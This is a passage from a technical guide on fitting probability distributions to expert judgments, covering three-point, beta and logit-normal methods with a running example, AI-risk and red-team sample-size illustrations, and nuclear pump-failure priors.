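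The fourth row describes what analysts do, often without noticing, when they enter an expert's plausible limits as the ends of a triangle. The mean comes out nearly right, but the method loses more than half the variance because it cuts off both tails. The running example follows this pattern. Perry and Greig, in *Estimating the Mean and Variance of Subjective Distributions*, proposed formulas that do not rely on the true distribution being a beta. In Keefer and Bodily's tests, their formula for the mean, (L + 0.95m + H)/2.95, was off by 0.4% on average. For 1%, 10% and 55% it gives 22.2%, closer to the crude triangle's 22.0% than to the widened triangle's 24.4%. Widening the triangle may therefore not be worth the trouble for a single bet on the event, but it matters to anyone who wants the chance that the probability exceeds 50%.

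The last method in the table puts 18.5% of the probability on the 5th percentile, 63% on the median and 18.5% on the 95th. If the expert placed her median at 18%, the mean would be 0.185 × 1% + 0.63 × 18% + 0.185 × 55% = 21.7%. These three weighted points can replace the whole curve when a model needs only means and variances, but they don't describe values below the 5th percentile or above the 95th.

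The method is also less accurate when the distribution of beliefs has an unusual shape. Keefer and Bodily tested it on lognormal distributions, which can be extremely skewed. When the standard deviation of the variable's logarithm was 1, the method underestimated the variance by 37%. At 1.5, it underestimated the variance by 77% and the mean by 8%. They advise against any three-point method for distributions that look very skewed or sharply peaked.

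In *Determining the Accuracy of the Triangular and PERT Distributions*, Khan, Bickel and Hammond (2023) compared both distributions with others that have the same minimum, maximum and mode, and found significant errors. Distributions defined by the median tended to fit better than those defined by the mode. An expert can also check a median more easily than a mode, by asking whether she would be equally willing to bet on a value above it or below it.

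### Ranges that are too narrow

All of this assumes that the analyst knows which percentiles the limits stand for. Even when asked for the 5th and 95th percentiles, experts tend to give ranges that are too narrow. *Debiasing Expert Overconfidence* (Clemen and Lichtendahl, 2002) proposes a Bayesian model that corrects the stated percentiles for this bias. Other researchers have tried to improve how the question is asked.

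The best-known attempt is the four-step question. The interviewer asks for a realistic lower limit, a realistic upper limit and a best guess, and then asks how confident the expert is that the truth lies between the limits. In the older three-point format, the interviewer fixes the confidence level in advance, often at 80%, and the expert gives limits to match. *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues, 2010) tested both formats on specialists in their own fields. Two groups of epidemiologists and public health experts, 21 and 24 people, estimated rates of infectious disease, and 34 ecologists and biologists estimated populations of marine invertebrates.

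Pooling the three studies, they found that ranges meant to be 80% likely to contain the truth contained it 68.1% of the time. They describe this as much less overconfidence than earlier studies had found, but if the errors were roughly normal, the ranges would still have to be almost 30% wider to reach 80%. In the two studies relevant to the comparison, the four-step question did better than the three-point one by 0.61 standard deviations, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.04 to 1.18, so the advantage could be large or almost nothing.

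In their guide, Hemming, Burgman and colleagues ask experts to keep the confidence level between 50% and 100%. An expert who gives 40% is saying that the truth probably lies outside her range, which is rarely what she thinks.

Since each expert may choose a different level, analysts rescale the ranges to a common one. *Assessing the Risk of a Canine Rabies Incursion in Northern Australia* does this for quantities such as the number of boats arriving from Indonesia and the number of dogs on each. Every range becomes an 80% interval by stretching the distance from the most likely value to each limit in proportion to the confidence levels:

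new minimum = m − (m − L) × 80/c

new maximum = m + (H − m) × 80/c

where c is the expert's confidence in percent. (The paper prints the ratio the other way up, which would narrow the range of a doubtful expert.) If the expert in the running example were 60% sure of her range, the stretched range would be −2% to 70%, and again the lower end is impossible. The proportional rule is also only approximate. A normal distribution needs a stretch of 1.52 to go from 60% to 80%, where the rule gives 1.33.

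When the input is itself the probability of a single event, the fourth step asks experts how confident they are in their own confidence, which is an old puzzle. The guide therefore drops that step and asks only for the lowest probability, the highest and the best guess. *Are Experts Well-Calibrated?* also separates the two cases, noting that researchers often define the bounds on a quantity by percentiles but give no such definition for the bounds on a probability.

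In the running example, her 1% and 55% have no confidence level attached. The guide also does not specify whether a best guess is a mode, a median or a mean, so treating 10% as the mode is also the analyst's assumption. Hemming and colleagues note that nobody has yet developed and tested a standard way to fit distributions to these answers. They recommend that analysts write down every assumption and show it to the experts before and during the process.

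Experts' answers are easier to check when someone will soon measure the quantity. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, asked 76 people in eight randomly assigned groups 14 questions about the Great Barrier Reef, on topics such as turtle strandings and days of warm water. Once the real figures came in, the researchers scored calibration (the share of ranges that contained the truth) separately from informativeness (how narrow the ranges were), because anyone can be well calibrated by giving very wide ranges. Pooled group estimates almost always beat those of individuals, and discussion followed by a second round of estimates improved them further. Every participant answered the four-step question, so the study cannot show how much the fourth step contributed. The results suggest that an analyst with one expert's range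 would gain more from asking several other people than from refining the curve.

### Keeping the range and dropping the curve

A more radical reply is that two limits justify only an interval. On this view, the analyst should carry 1% and 55% through the model without assuming a distribution between them. If the event would cost $4 million, the expected loss is then between $40,000 and $2.2 million.

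The interval reflects how little the expert said, but it often fails to settle a decision. Suppose a precaution costs $300,000 and would remove the risk entirely. It pays for itself if the probability is above 7.5%, but the interval extends well to both sides of that figure. The triangular and PERT means, 22% and 16%, are both above it, so either curve would justify buying the precaution. The interval depends as much as the curves do on what the expert meant by her limits. If she is only 90% sure of them, the expected loss could lie outside the interval.

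Lohn (2026) also objects to curves in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology about the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, or p(doom). Probability distributions improve on single numbers, he writes, but they impose a structure, such as a flat or bell-shaped curve, that the evidence rarely justifies. He wants policymakers to keep asking experts for a probability, rather than only an interval, and also to ask how certain they are that the catastrophe will happen and how certain they are that it will not.

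The answers need not add up to 100%, and the remainder is ignorance. Lohn's example is a six-sided die of which we have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. Our certainty of rolling a star is 1/6, our certainty of not rolling one is 2/6, and the remaining 3/6 is ignorance. Using terms from Dempster-Shafer theory, a mathematical treatment of evidence, Lohn calls the first number the Belief in a star. The Plausibility of a star is 1 minus the certainty against it, which here is 1 − 2/6 = 4/6. To get back to a probability, Lohn divides the certainty for by the sum of the certainties for and against. For the die this gives 1/3, the share of stars among the sides we have seen.

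The scheme can reveal what a disagreement is about. Lohn takes two groups from an earlier study, which put the probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 25% and 0.1%. Both could have the same Belief, 0.05%, if the worried group had almost no evidence against extinction and the sceptics were about 50% certain that it would not happen. The groups would then disagree only about the case against extinction. The extra questions are needed to find out whether this is so.

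An analyst cannot extract these numbers from an ordinary range afterwards. If we treat the running example's 1% as Belief and 55% as Plausibility, the certainty against the event is 45% and Lohn's rule gives a probability of 0.01/0.46, or 2.2%, whereas the expert said 10%. Lohn warns that Belief and Plausibility are not always lower and upper bounds on a probability, particularly after an analyst has combined the judgments of conflicting experts.

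The method also requires choices that affect the answer as much as the choice of a curve does. Lohn combines two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If the rest of each expert's 100% is ignorance, their joint Belief is 32% and the Plausibility is 100%. If the rest is certainty that no catastrophe will happen, the joint Belief falls to 4.2% under one standard rule for combining evidence and to 3% under another. The second rule puts the Plausibility at 32%. Lohn grants that the variety of rules, some with paradoxical results, is an important shortcoming. He also accepts that experts have less practice answering these questions than giving probabilities, so their answers may be less accurate. His main aim is to describe and communicate uncertainty better, and asking the two extra questions for that purpose takes very little effort. An analyst who wants to run a Monte Carlo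 simulation must still choose a distribution to draw values from.

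## The beta distribution

A beta distribution in its basic form covers the whole interval from 0 to 1, so an analyst can put it on a probability or a fraction without the minimum and maximum that the triangular and PERT distributions need. Two positive numbers, α and β, set the shape, and the density at a value p is

f(p) = p^(α−1) (1 − p)^(β−1) / B(α, β)

where B(α, β) is the same constant as in the PERT density. The mean and variance are

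mean = α/(α + β)

variance = mean × (1 − mean)/(α + β + 1)

Beta(2, 18) has a mean of 10% and a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points. Beta(4, 36) has the same mean but a standard deviation of only 4.7 points. The ratio of α to β determines the mean, and for a given mean, a larger α + β makes the distribution narrower.

### Adding up successes and failures

The beta distribution owes much of its popularity to how easily it absorbs new data. Suppose an event can happen repeatedly, with the same unknown probability p on every trial, and an analyst starts with a Beta(α, β) distribution for p. Statisticians call this starting distribution the prior. If p were known, the probability of seeing s successes and f failures in a particular order would be p^s (1 − p)^f. Bayes' theorem tells the analyst to multiply the prior density by this probability and rescale. The exponents simply add, giving

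p^(α+s−1) (1 − p)^(β+f−1)

which is the shape of Beta(α + s, β + f). An analyst who starts from Beta(2, 18) and sees 3 successes and 7 failures moves to Beta(5, 25), and the mean rises from 10% to 16.7%.

Since real observations add to α and β, the starting values can be read as observations too. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, interpret a beta distribution as equivalent to having seen α events in α + β trials. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) gives an example of how the size of α + β affects updating. Two people start with a mean of 1/100, one with Beta(1, 99) and the other with Beta(10, 990). After 100 failures, the first has a mean of 1/200, while the second has moved only to 1/110.

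AI evaluators use the same arithmetic when a language model gives different answers to the same prompt. The 2025 paper *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* gives each prompt its own beta distribution and updates it after every attempt. In a single run of MT-Bench, a test of chat models, two models each won about half the time, which suggested that they were interchangeable. The beta distributions showed that one model would win more than 75% of the time on 23 prompts, and the other would do so on about 20 different prompts.

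For an event that can happen at most once, there are no repeated trials to count. The sum α + β then describes only how tightly someone's belief clusters around its mean, and is a number of observations only in a figurative sense.

### No events in 100 trials

The starting values matter most when the event has never happened. Bayes in 1763 and Laplace in 1774 both used a flat distribution, Beta(1, 1), according to Agresti's slides on the history of the subject. After 100 trials without the event, it becomes Beta(1, 101). Another common choice, named after Harold Jeffreys, is Beta(½, ½), which puts more probability near 0 and 1. The table compares these two with Beta(1, 999), which suits someone who already expects a rate of about 1 in 1,000.

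| Prior | After 100 trials without the event | Mean | 95th percentile | Chance of at least one event in the next 100 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, Beta(1, 1) | Beta(1, 101) | 0.98% | 2.9% | 50% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(½, ½) | Beta(½, 100½) | 0.50% | 1.9% | 29% |
| Beta(1, 999) | Beta(1, 1,099) | 0.09% | 0.27% | 8% |

The flat and Jeffreys priors are both meant to express ignorance, but after 100 trials without the event, the flat prior gives about twice the mean of the Jeffreys prior. With 30 events in 100 trials, the means would be 30.4% and 30.2%. A third "ignorance" prior, Beta(0, 0), isn't a proper distribution, and 100 trials without the event would leave all its probability at zero.

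Statisticians have not agreed on which prior is best when the aim is to add no information. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, support the flat prior. Agresti's slides report R. A. Fisher's old objection that a distribution that is flat on one scale is not flat on another. Winkler and colleagues think the search for such a prior is misguided for rare events, because all these priors put half their probability above 50%, which hardly anyone believes about, say, the rate of a drug's side effects. They prefer a prior based on what people already know.

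Their main example is Casey, the newborn daughter of one of the authors. She was the first baby to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder after about 13,000 correct negatives in an experimental screening programme. To estimate the chance that she had the disorder, they needed the test's false-positive rate. A common rule of thumb puts the upper 95% limit at 3/n after n trials without an event, here 3/13,000. With that rate, and a disorder that affects 1 baby in 250,000, the chance that Casey had it was 1.8%. With the observed false-positive rate of zero, the chance was 100%. After consulting medical experts, they chose a Beta(1, 999) prior, updated it to Beta(1, 13,999) and used its mean of 1/14,000. This gave 5.3%, nearly three times the figure from the supposedly cautious upper limit.

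Testers of AI systems face a similar calculation when no prompt in a test draws a harmful answer. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives 299 as the number of prompts required, because a system that answers 1% of prompts harmfully would have less than a 5% chance of getting through that many without a harmful answer. Beta distributions give a similar number from a flat prior, where 298 clean answers bring the 95th percentile down to 1%. From the Jeffreys prior, about 190 are enough. A clean run can still happen when the true rate is above zero, and *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) calculates that 299 trials in a row will come up clean 22% of the time when the rate is 0.5%. These figures assume roughly independent trials, so 299 rewordings of one request would be much weaker evidence.

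The prior can dominate a forecast even after decades of data. *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (Davidson, 2021) treats each year since 1956 as one attempt to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. After 64 years without success, the flat prior becomes Beta(1, 65), which gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036, while the Jeffreys prior gives 11%. But both start with a 50% chance of success in the first year, and the flat prior implies a 91% chance within ten years, which no one should have believed in 1956. When Davidson started from Beta(1, 299) instead, the forecast fell to 4%. He found that the prior's mean affected the answer more than any other input and was also the hardest to determine. One weakness he lists is that the method counts only failures and ignores evidence about how close AI systems have come.

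### Peaks, J-shapes and U-shapes

When α and β are both above 1, the density has a single peak at (α − 1)/(α + β − 2) and falls to zero at both ends. When only one parameter is below 1, the density rises without limit towards one end, forming a J-shape. When both are below 1, it rises without limit towards both ends, forming a U-shape. All four distributions in the next table have a mean of 10%.

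| Distribution | Shape | Standard deviation | Probability below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(2, 18) | Single peak at 5.6% | 6.5 points | 1.5% |
| Beta(1, 9) | Highest at 0, then falling | 9.0 points | 8.6% |
| Beta(0.5, 4.5) | J-shape, unlimited at 0 | 12.2 points | 23% |
| Beta(0.1, 0.9) | U-shape, unlimited at 0 and 1 | 21.2 points | 62% |

A U-shaped distribution is suitable when we think the answer is almost certainly yes or almost certainly no but don't know which. It would suit the bias of a coin from Pearl's faulty machine, which makes mostly double-headed and double-tailed coins.

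The PERT distribution, whose α and β add up to 6 and are each at least 1, cannot take these shapes. Analysts who don't use PERT can impose the same restriction, because a beta distribution has a peak strictly between 0 and 1 only if both parameters are above 1. If an analyst asks an expert for a "most likely value", gets 10%, and fits a beta with its peak there, the fit excludes every J-shape and U-shape. But the expert may think the event is probably close to impossible, with some chance of being likely. Her most likely value would then be zero, though few people would give that answer for something they are worried about. Asking how much probability she puts below 1% would show whether this is her view.

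Every beta distribution, even a J-shaped one, gives any single value a probability of zero, so it cannot express a 10% chance that the event is impossible. *Bernoulli Trials With Skewed Propensities for Certification and Validation* (2020) describes another proposal by Jeffreys, which puts a lump of probability on each end and spreads the rest evenly between them. With a quarter of the probability on each end, 100 trials without the event raise the probability that the event is impossible to 101/103, or 98%. That result depends heavily on the size of the lumps, and the paper calls the construction ad hoc. Davidson handles the same problem by giving AGI a separate 10% chance of being impossible.

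### Setting a beta from judgment

With two unknowns, an analyst needs two facts from the expert. Mikkola, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Prior knowledge elicitation*, review the methods, many of which ask for a central value and then for some measure of spread. If the answers are a mean m and a standard deviation s, then

α + β = m(1 − m)/s² − 1

and α is m times that sum. *bayprior* (2026), a software package for setting priors, gives the example of a response rate with a mean of 35% and a standard deviation of 10 points. The sum is 21.75, and the result is Beta(7.6, 14.1). This method can produce a J-shape without anyone noticing. For a mean of 10%, any standard deviation above 9 points pushes α below 1.

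Other methods have the expert express her confidence in terms of evidence. In the equivalent-sample method, she gives a mean and the number of observations her knowledge is worth. In the hypothetical-sample method, she gives a mean and revises it after hearing an imaginary result. Suppose her mean is 16% and the analyst asks her to imagine ten trials without the event. If she lowers her mean to 8%, α + β for her original distribution must be 10, and if she lowers it only to 12%, α + β must be 30. Both methods make little sense for an event that can happen only once.

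Percentiles are often easier to judge than a standard deviation. SHELF, a set of documents and software by Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley for running expert interviews, can work from an expert's quartiles. When the analyst also enters lower and upper limits, it fits a beta stretched between them. *Uncertainty representation for early phase clinical test evaluations* (2020) compares finding the beta closest to three percentiles with matching the mode and the 95th percentile exactly.

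A beta distribution that matches a few estimates exactly can still be unrealistic elsewhere, especially for rare events. Winkler and colleagues imagine a new contrast agent, a substance given to patients before a scan. The old agent causes a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients, so they use 0.15% as the mean for the new one and assume a 95% chance that the rate is below 0.75%. The fit is Beta(0.042, 27.96). Both estimates seem modest, but the fitted distribution puts half its probability on rates below about one in a billion, which a doctor who expects 0.15% would surely reject. After 167 patients without a reaction, the mean falls to 0.022%. If one of the 167 had reacted, the mean would have been 0.53%, about 25 times higher.

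*Improved control of Dirichlet location and scale near the boundary* (2024) examines the same problem using a prior with a mean of 1 in 1,000 and an α + β of 10. About 90% of that prior's probability lies below one in a million. For a wide span of true values, the resulting 95% ranges contained the true value far less than 95% of the time, and the method failed even when the prior's mean was exactly right. The paper recommends choosing the prior by where its density is high instead of by its mean.

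The expert in the running example gave three numbers, one more than a beta distribution can generally match. The table shows four beta distributions that each match some of what she said. One follows *Elicitation, measuring bias, checking for prior-data conflict and inference with a Dirichlet prior* (2017), which combines a mode with an interval that the expert is "virtually certain" of, here taken to mean 99% probability.

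| What the analyst matches | Distribution | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median of 10%, 5th percentile near 1% | Beta(1, 6.6) | 0.8% | 10.0% | 36.5% | 13.2% |
| Mode of 10%, 99% of the probability between 1% and 55% | Beta(1.9, 9.0) | 3.2% | 15.3% | 38.5% | 17.4% |
| 5th percentile of 1%, 95th of 55% | Beta(0.90, 3.55) | 1.0% | 15.7% | 55.0% | 20.2% |
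| Mode of 10%, 95th percentile of 55% | Beta(1.39, 4.47) | 3.0% | 20.5% | 55.0% | 23.7% |

If her 10% was a median, Beta(1, 6.6) fits it and nearly fits her lower limit, but its 95th percentile is 36.5%, not the 55% she gave. Raising the upper end requires lowering β, which also raises the median. The beta that matches both limits has an α below 1, so its density is highest at zero, which contradicts her "most likely 10%". The means range from 13% to 24%, a wider gap than between the PERT and triangular means. Showing the expert the percentiles she did not supply would help the analyst choose among the four. For instance, if she thinks the chance of a value below 3% is more than 5%, both distributions with a mode of 10% are wrong for her.

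## Log-odds and the logit-normal distribution

A logit-normal distribution puts a normal distribution on the log-odds of a probability. No beta distribution matches all three numbers in the running example, but a logit-normal distribution matches them exactly if the expert's 10% is a median and her 1% and 55% are the 5th and 95th percentiles.

### Odds and log-odds

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, p/(1 − p). A probability of 10% corresponds to odds of 0.1/0.9, or 1 to 9. The log-odds, also called the logit, is the natural logarithm of the odds. A log-odds of x corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

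| Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | −6.91 |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −4.60 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | −2.20 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 2.20 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 4.60 |
| 99.9% | 999 to 1 | 6.91 |

Log-odds can take any real value, and replacing an event with its opposite only changes the sign. Adding a fixed amount to the log-odds multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. Adding 2.40 multiplies the odds by 11, which raises a probability of 1% to 10%, 10% to 55%, and 90% to 99%. Adding 0.69 doubles the odds, which raises 1% to 1.98%, 50% to 66.7%, and 99% to 99.5%.

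Evidence works in the same way. Suppose an observation is three times as likely if the event is going to happen as if it is not. By Bayes' theorem, the observation triples the odds, whatever they were before. It raises a probability of 1% to 2.9%, 50% to 75% and 90% to 96.4%, and each time the log-odds rise by 1.10.

Probabilities near 0 or 1 are hard to tell apart on a linear scale. The difference between 0.1% and 1% is 0.9 percentage points, the same as between 50% and 50.9%. But an event with a probability of 1% happens ten times as often as one with a probability of 0.1%, while events with probabilities of 50% and 50.9% happen almost equally often. In log-odds, the first pair is 2.31 apart and the second only 0.04.

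Whether the ratio matters depends on the use. If the event would cost $4 million, the expected loss differs by $36,000 in both pairs, so the ordinary scale is right for a single bet of that size. Ratios matter when a model multiplies the probability by other numbers, or when an analyst compares many rare failures and one is ten times as common as another. Near 1, the ratio of failure probabilities matters in the same way, since a safety system that works 99.9% of the time fails a tenth as often as one that works 99% of the time. For the fraction of research that is automated, the odds are the automated part divided by the part left to people, which makes them useful for calculating speed-ups.

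### A normal curve on another scale

A quantity has a logit-normal distribution if its log-odds follow a normal distribution, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Its density at a value p is

f(p) = exp(−(logit(p) − μ)²/(2σ²)) / (σ√(2π) p(1 − p))

To generate a random value, a computer draws Z from a standard normal distribution, calculates the log-odds μ + σZ and converts them to a probability. With μ = −2.20 and σ = 1.46, a draw of Z = 0.5 gives log-odds of −1.47 and a probability of 18.7%. The result always lies between 0 and 1, so the analyst never has to discard a draw.

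The distribution goes back to the statistician Norman Johnson. In his thesis, as van Dorp and Jones (2020), in *The Johnson System of Frequency Curves*, recount, he developed a set of transformations of the normal distribution, which became popular in the second half of the twentieth century. Johnson (1949), in *Systems of Frequency Curves Generated by Methods of Translation*, summarized the work. His idea was to find a function that turns a variable into a standard normal one, and each type of function generates a family of curves. For a variable bounded at both ends, Johnson's function is

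z = γ + δ ln((x − ξ)/(ξ + λ − x))

where ξ is the lower bound, λ is the width of the interval, and γ and δ determine the shape. With ξ = 0 and λ = 1, this is the logit-normal distribution with μ = −γ/δ and σ = 1/δ. With other bounds it stretches over any interval, just as the PERT distribution stretches the beta. SAS's *The Johnson SB distribution* (2020) lists the bounded family beside the normal, the lognormal (the distribution of a quantity whose logarithm is normal) and an unbounded family. Together they offer one curve for every feasible combination of skewness and kurtosis, which measure how lopsided a distribution is and how heavy its tails are.

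Aitchison and Shen (1980), in *Logistic-Normal Distributions*, formally defined distributions that other researchers were already using implicitly. They covered the general case of several shares that add up to 100%, such as the proportions of minerals in a rock. With only two shares, p and 1 − p, their distribution reduces to the logit-normal, which many engineers and statisticians also call logistic-normal.

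### Fitting the running example

The expert's three numbers have odds of 1 to 99, 1 to 9 and 11 to 9. Each is 11 times the one before, so they are equally spaced in log-odds and a normal distribution can fit all three exactly. Its mean is μ = ln(1/9) = −2.20. The 95th percentile of a normal distribution lies 1.645 standard deviations above the median, so σ = ln(11)/1.645 = 1.46.

The fitted distribution puts half its probability between 4.0% and 22.9%. It gives a 5% chance of a value above 55% and a 1% chance of a value above 77%, whereas the triangular and PERT distributions with a maximum of 55% exclude any value above 55%.

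The fit is exact only because of the numbers she happened to give. If she had given an upper limit of 40%, with odds of 2 to 3, the upward step would have multiplied the odds by 6, and the downward step would still have divided them by 11. The upper limit would then imply σ = 1.09 and the lower limit σ = 1.46, and no single logit-normal would match both, because the distribution, like the beta, has only two parameters.

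### The mean and the peak

Converting log-odds to probabilities preserves percentiles, because a larger log-odds always means a larger probability. The median log-odds is −2.20, so the median probability is 10%. The mean and mode cannot be converted this way.

A two-value example shows why the mean changes. Suppose the probability is equally likely to be 1% or 55%. The average of their log-odds is −2.20, which converts back to exactly 10%, but the average of the probabilities is 28%. The fitted distribution has a mean of 16.5%, which is the probability an expert who accepts that distribution should use when betting on a single event.

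The mean has no closed-form formula, so analysts calculate it numerically. The standard deviation in the example is 17.4 percentage points, so the average of 10,000 random draws has a standard error of about 0.17 points, which is small enough for most forecasts. A quick approximation divides μ by √(1 + πσ²/8) and converts the result to a probability. It also gives 16.5% in the example, but it is inaccurate for rare events. With μ = −7.7 and σ = 1.3, it gives 0.25%, although the true mean is about 0.1%.

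Statisticians were still working on better methods in 2026. *Inferential applications of the moments of the logit-normal distribution* (2026) treats the mean as the main difficulty, because a recurrence relation gives the rest. For the average of the squared probability, which determines the variance, it is

E(p²) = E(p) − dE(p)/dμ

so someone who can calculate the mean for any μ can also calculate its slope and hence the variance. *The logistic-normal integral and the moments of the logistic-normal distribution* (2026) relates the mean to the Mordell integral, a function known from number theory. The integral has exact values on a grid of points, and the paper calculates the mean by interpolating between these or by summing a series.

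The mode moves much further than the mean. On the log-odds scale, the fitted curve peaks at −2.20, or 10%. On the ordinary scale, the density peaks at about 1.4%. This happens because a given step in log-odds covers far less width near the ends of the interval than in the middle. Around 1.4%, a small step in log-odds contains only 37% as much probability as the same step around 10%, but it covers a stretch of the ordinary scale 6.6 times narrower. The density there is therefore 2.4 times as high. In general, the peak on the ordinary scale satisfies

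logit(mode) = μ − σ²(1 − 2 × mode)

and a computer finds it by trial and improvement.

The "most likely value" therefore depends on the scale. If the expert pictures her curve on an ordinary 0 to 100% axis, with its peak at 10%, the fit above is wrong. A logit-normal with its ordinary peak at 10% and its 95th percentile at 55% has μ = −1.42 and σ = 0.99. Its median is 19.5% and its mean is 23.3%, close to the 23.7% mean of the beta distribution with the same peak and 95th percentile. Its 5th percentile is 4.6%, which does not match her lower limit if that was a percentile. The two readings of "most likely" give means that differ by almost seven percentage points.

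A large σ produces two peaks. If the median is 50%, the density has a single peak in the middle when σ is at most √2, or about 1.41, and one on each side when σ is larger. If an expert gives a median of 50%, a 5th percentile of 3.6% and a 95th of 96.4%, then σ = 2 and the density peaks at 2.1% and 97.9%, where it is almost twice as high as at 50%. She may have meant only that she had very little idea, but the curve implies that the answer is probably near one end or the other. With a median of 10%, a second peak appears once σ exceeds about 2.34, which corresponds to a 5th percentile of 0.24% and a 95th of 84%. An analyst who collects very wide ranges should plot the result on the ordinary scale before using it.

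### Answers of exactly 0% or 100%

An estimate of exactly 0 has odds of 0, so its log-odds are minus infinity. An estimate of exactly 1 has infinite odds, so its log-odds are also infinite. A single such answer makes the average log-odds of a whole group infinite, and people do answer 0% and 100%. One common remedy is to replace these answers with 1% and 99%, as the analyst of one survey on AI risk did.

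The choice of replacement can matter more than it appears to. Suppose nine experts say 10% and one says 0%, and the analyst averages their log-odds. The table shows the average, converted back to a probability, for three replacements for the 0%.

| Value used in place of 0% | Average of the log-odds, as a probability | Ordinary average |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.0% | 9.1% |
| 0.1% | 6.5% | 9.0% |
| 1 in a million | 3.4% | 9.0% |

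The replacement hardly affects the ordinary average. The log-odds average falls by more than half between the first row and the last, although the expert's answer has not changed.

Replacing 0% with 1% assumes that someone who answers 0% believes the same as someone who answers 1%. People who round to the nearest whole percent would answer 0% only for a probability below 0.5%, so 1% is outside the range they could have meant. Others may mean that the event is impossible, which no positive number can represent. The 1% floor also raises the most sceptical experts' answers while leaving an answer of 2% unchanged. If the original question allowed the answer "less than 1 in 1,000", the analyst would not have to guess. Otherwise, running the calculation with two or three replacements shows how much the result depends on the guess.

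Like the beta, the logit-normal distribution cannot include a chance that the event is impossible, so an analyst has to add that chance separately.

### Failure probabilities in nuclear plants

Nuclear engineers have worked with small, uncertain probabilities for decades. In a probabilistic risk assessment, they model how a plant's systems and operators respond to the first event of an accident, and trace each way the response can fail down to basic events, such as a pump not starting. They assign a distribution to each basic event's failure probability or rate and carry these distributions through the model. *Handbook of Parameter Estimation for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Atwood, LaChance and colleagues, 2003), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, gives guidance on estimating these inputs and their uncertainty from one plant's records or from generic data.

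The lognormal distribution was the traditional choice. Engineers describe its spread with an error factor, which is the 95th percentile divided by the median. An error factor of 10 means that the 95th percentile is 100 times the 5th. Kelly, Youngblood and Vedros (2010), in *Minimally Informative Prior Distributions for PSA*, point out that a lognormal has no upper limit, whereas a probability cannot exceed 1. (PSA, probabilistic safety assessment, is another name for the same kind of study.) With a median of 1 in 1,000 and an error factor of 10, the chance of a value above 1 is negligible, about 4 in 10 million. With a median of 10% and the same error factor, it is 5%. Kelly and colleagues recommend considering the logistic-normal for probabilities because it has a similarly heavy tail but stays below 1. For rare events the two distributions nearly coincide, because odds of 1 to 999 are almost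 equal to a probability of 1 in 1,000.

Engineers also use the beta distribution, mainly because updating it with new data takes only addition, which a spreadsheet can do. Updating a logit-normal requires numerical integration. Kelly and colleagues consider this less important now that free software does the integration, and they object to the beta's light tail. Their example is 50 attempts to start a motor-driven pump with a mean failure probability of 0.1%. The usual beta prior is approximately Beta(0.498, 498). They compare it with a logit-normal that has the same mean and 95th percentile (μ = −7.7, σ = 1.3). The table gives the mean failure probability after the 50 attempts, calculated from these parameters. The last column starts from the Jeffreys prior, which uses no information about pumps.

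| Failures in 50 attempts | Beta prior | Logit-normal prior | Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09% | 0.09% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 4.7% | 10.8% |
| 10 | 1.9% | 13% | 20.6% |
| 25 | 4.6% | 41% | 50% |

The two informed priors lead to similar estimates when the pump never fails. If it fails half the time, the beta prior still gives a failure probability below 5%, because it acts like a record of almost 500 earlier successes. Its 99.9th percentile is about 1%, compared with 2% to 3% for the logit-normal. This difference is small on the probability scale, but it is enough for the data to outweigh the logit-normal prior.

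A pump with 25 failures in 50 attempts is clearly broken, so the choice of prior matters in practice mainly in the middle rows, where an engineer might wonder whether the pump has deteriorated or had bad luck. Kelly and colleagues also examine a prior that allows for both possibilities. It mixes two beta distributions, with a 99% chance that the pump is in its normal state and a 1% chance that it is in a degraded state with a mean failure probability of 1%. For up to 3 failures, the mixture gives means similar to those of the logit-normal. After 10 failures it gives only 5.75%, because the weight has shifted to the degraded state, whose beta distribution also has a light tail. The analyst also has to choose five numbers, which Kelly and colleagues see as a significant disadvantage.

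They also test a Cauchy distribution, which has much heavier tails, on the log-odds. With 0 or 1 failures this prior moderates the estimate, and with 2 or more the data dominate. But with their parameters, the prior gives about an 8% chance that the pump fails more than half the time. Few engineers would believe this, so the Cauchy prior is better suited to detecting a conflict with the data than to recording an expert's judgment.

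Pooling data from many plants does not remove the problem. In guidance on modeling how failure probabilities vary from plant to plant, Kelly and Atwood warn that the average can be very sensitive to the type of distribution the analyst assumes for that variation.

### Whether experts think in log-odds

An interviewer can ask an expert for a median and two percentiles as ordinary probabilities and convert them to log-odds afterwards, because percentiles carry over between scales. This helps because experts think in percentages or in phrases like "one in a hundred", and few of them could place a belief on a scale from −7 to 7.

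The harder problem is that the logit-normal is symmetric in log-odds. If its median is 10%, a value above 55% is as likely as a value below 1%. Someone who estimates "10%, give or take 5 points" means a range that is symmetric in percentage points. If 10% is her median and 15% her 95th percentile, the fitted logit-normal has a 5th percentile of 6.5% instead of the 5% she gave. The error is small for a range this narrow, but it grows when the range is wide or close to zero.

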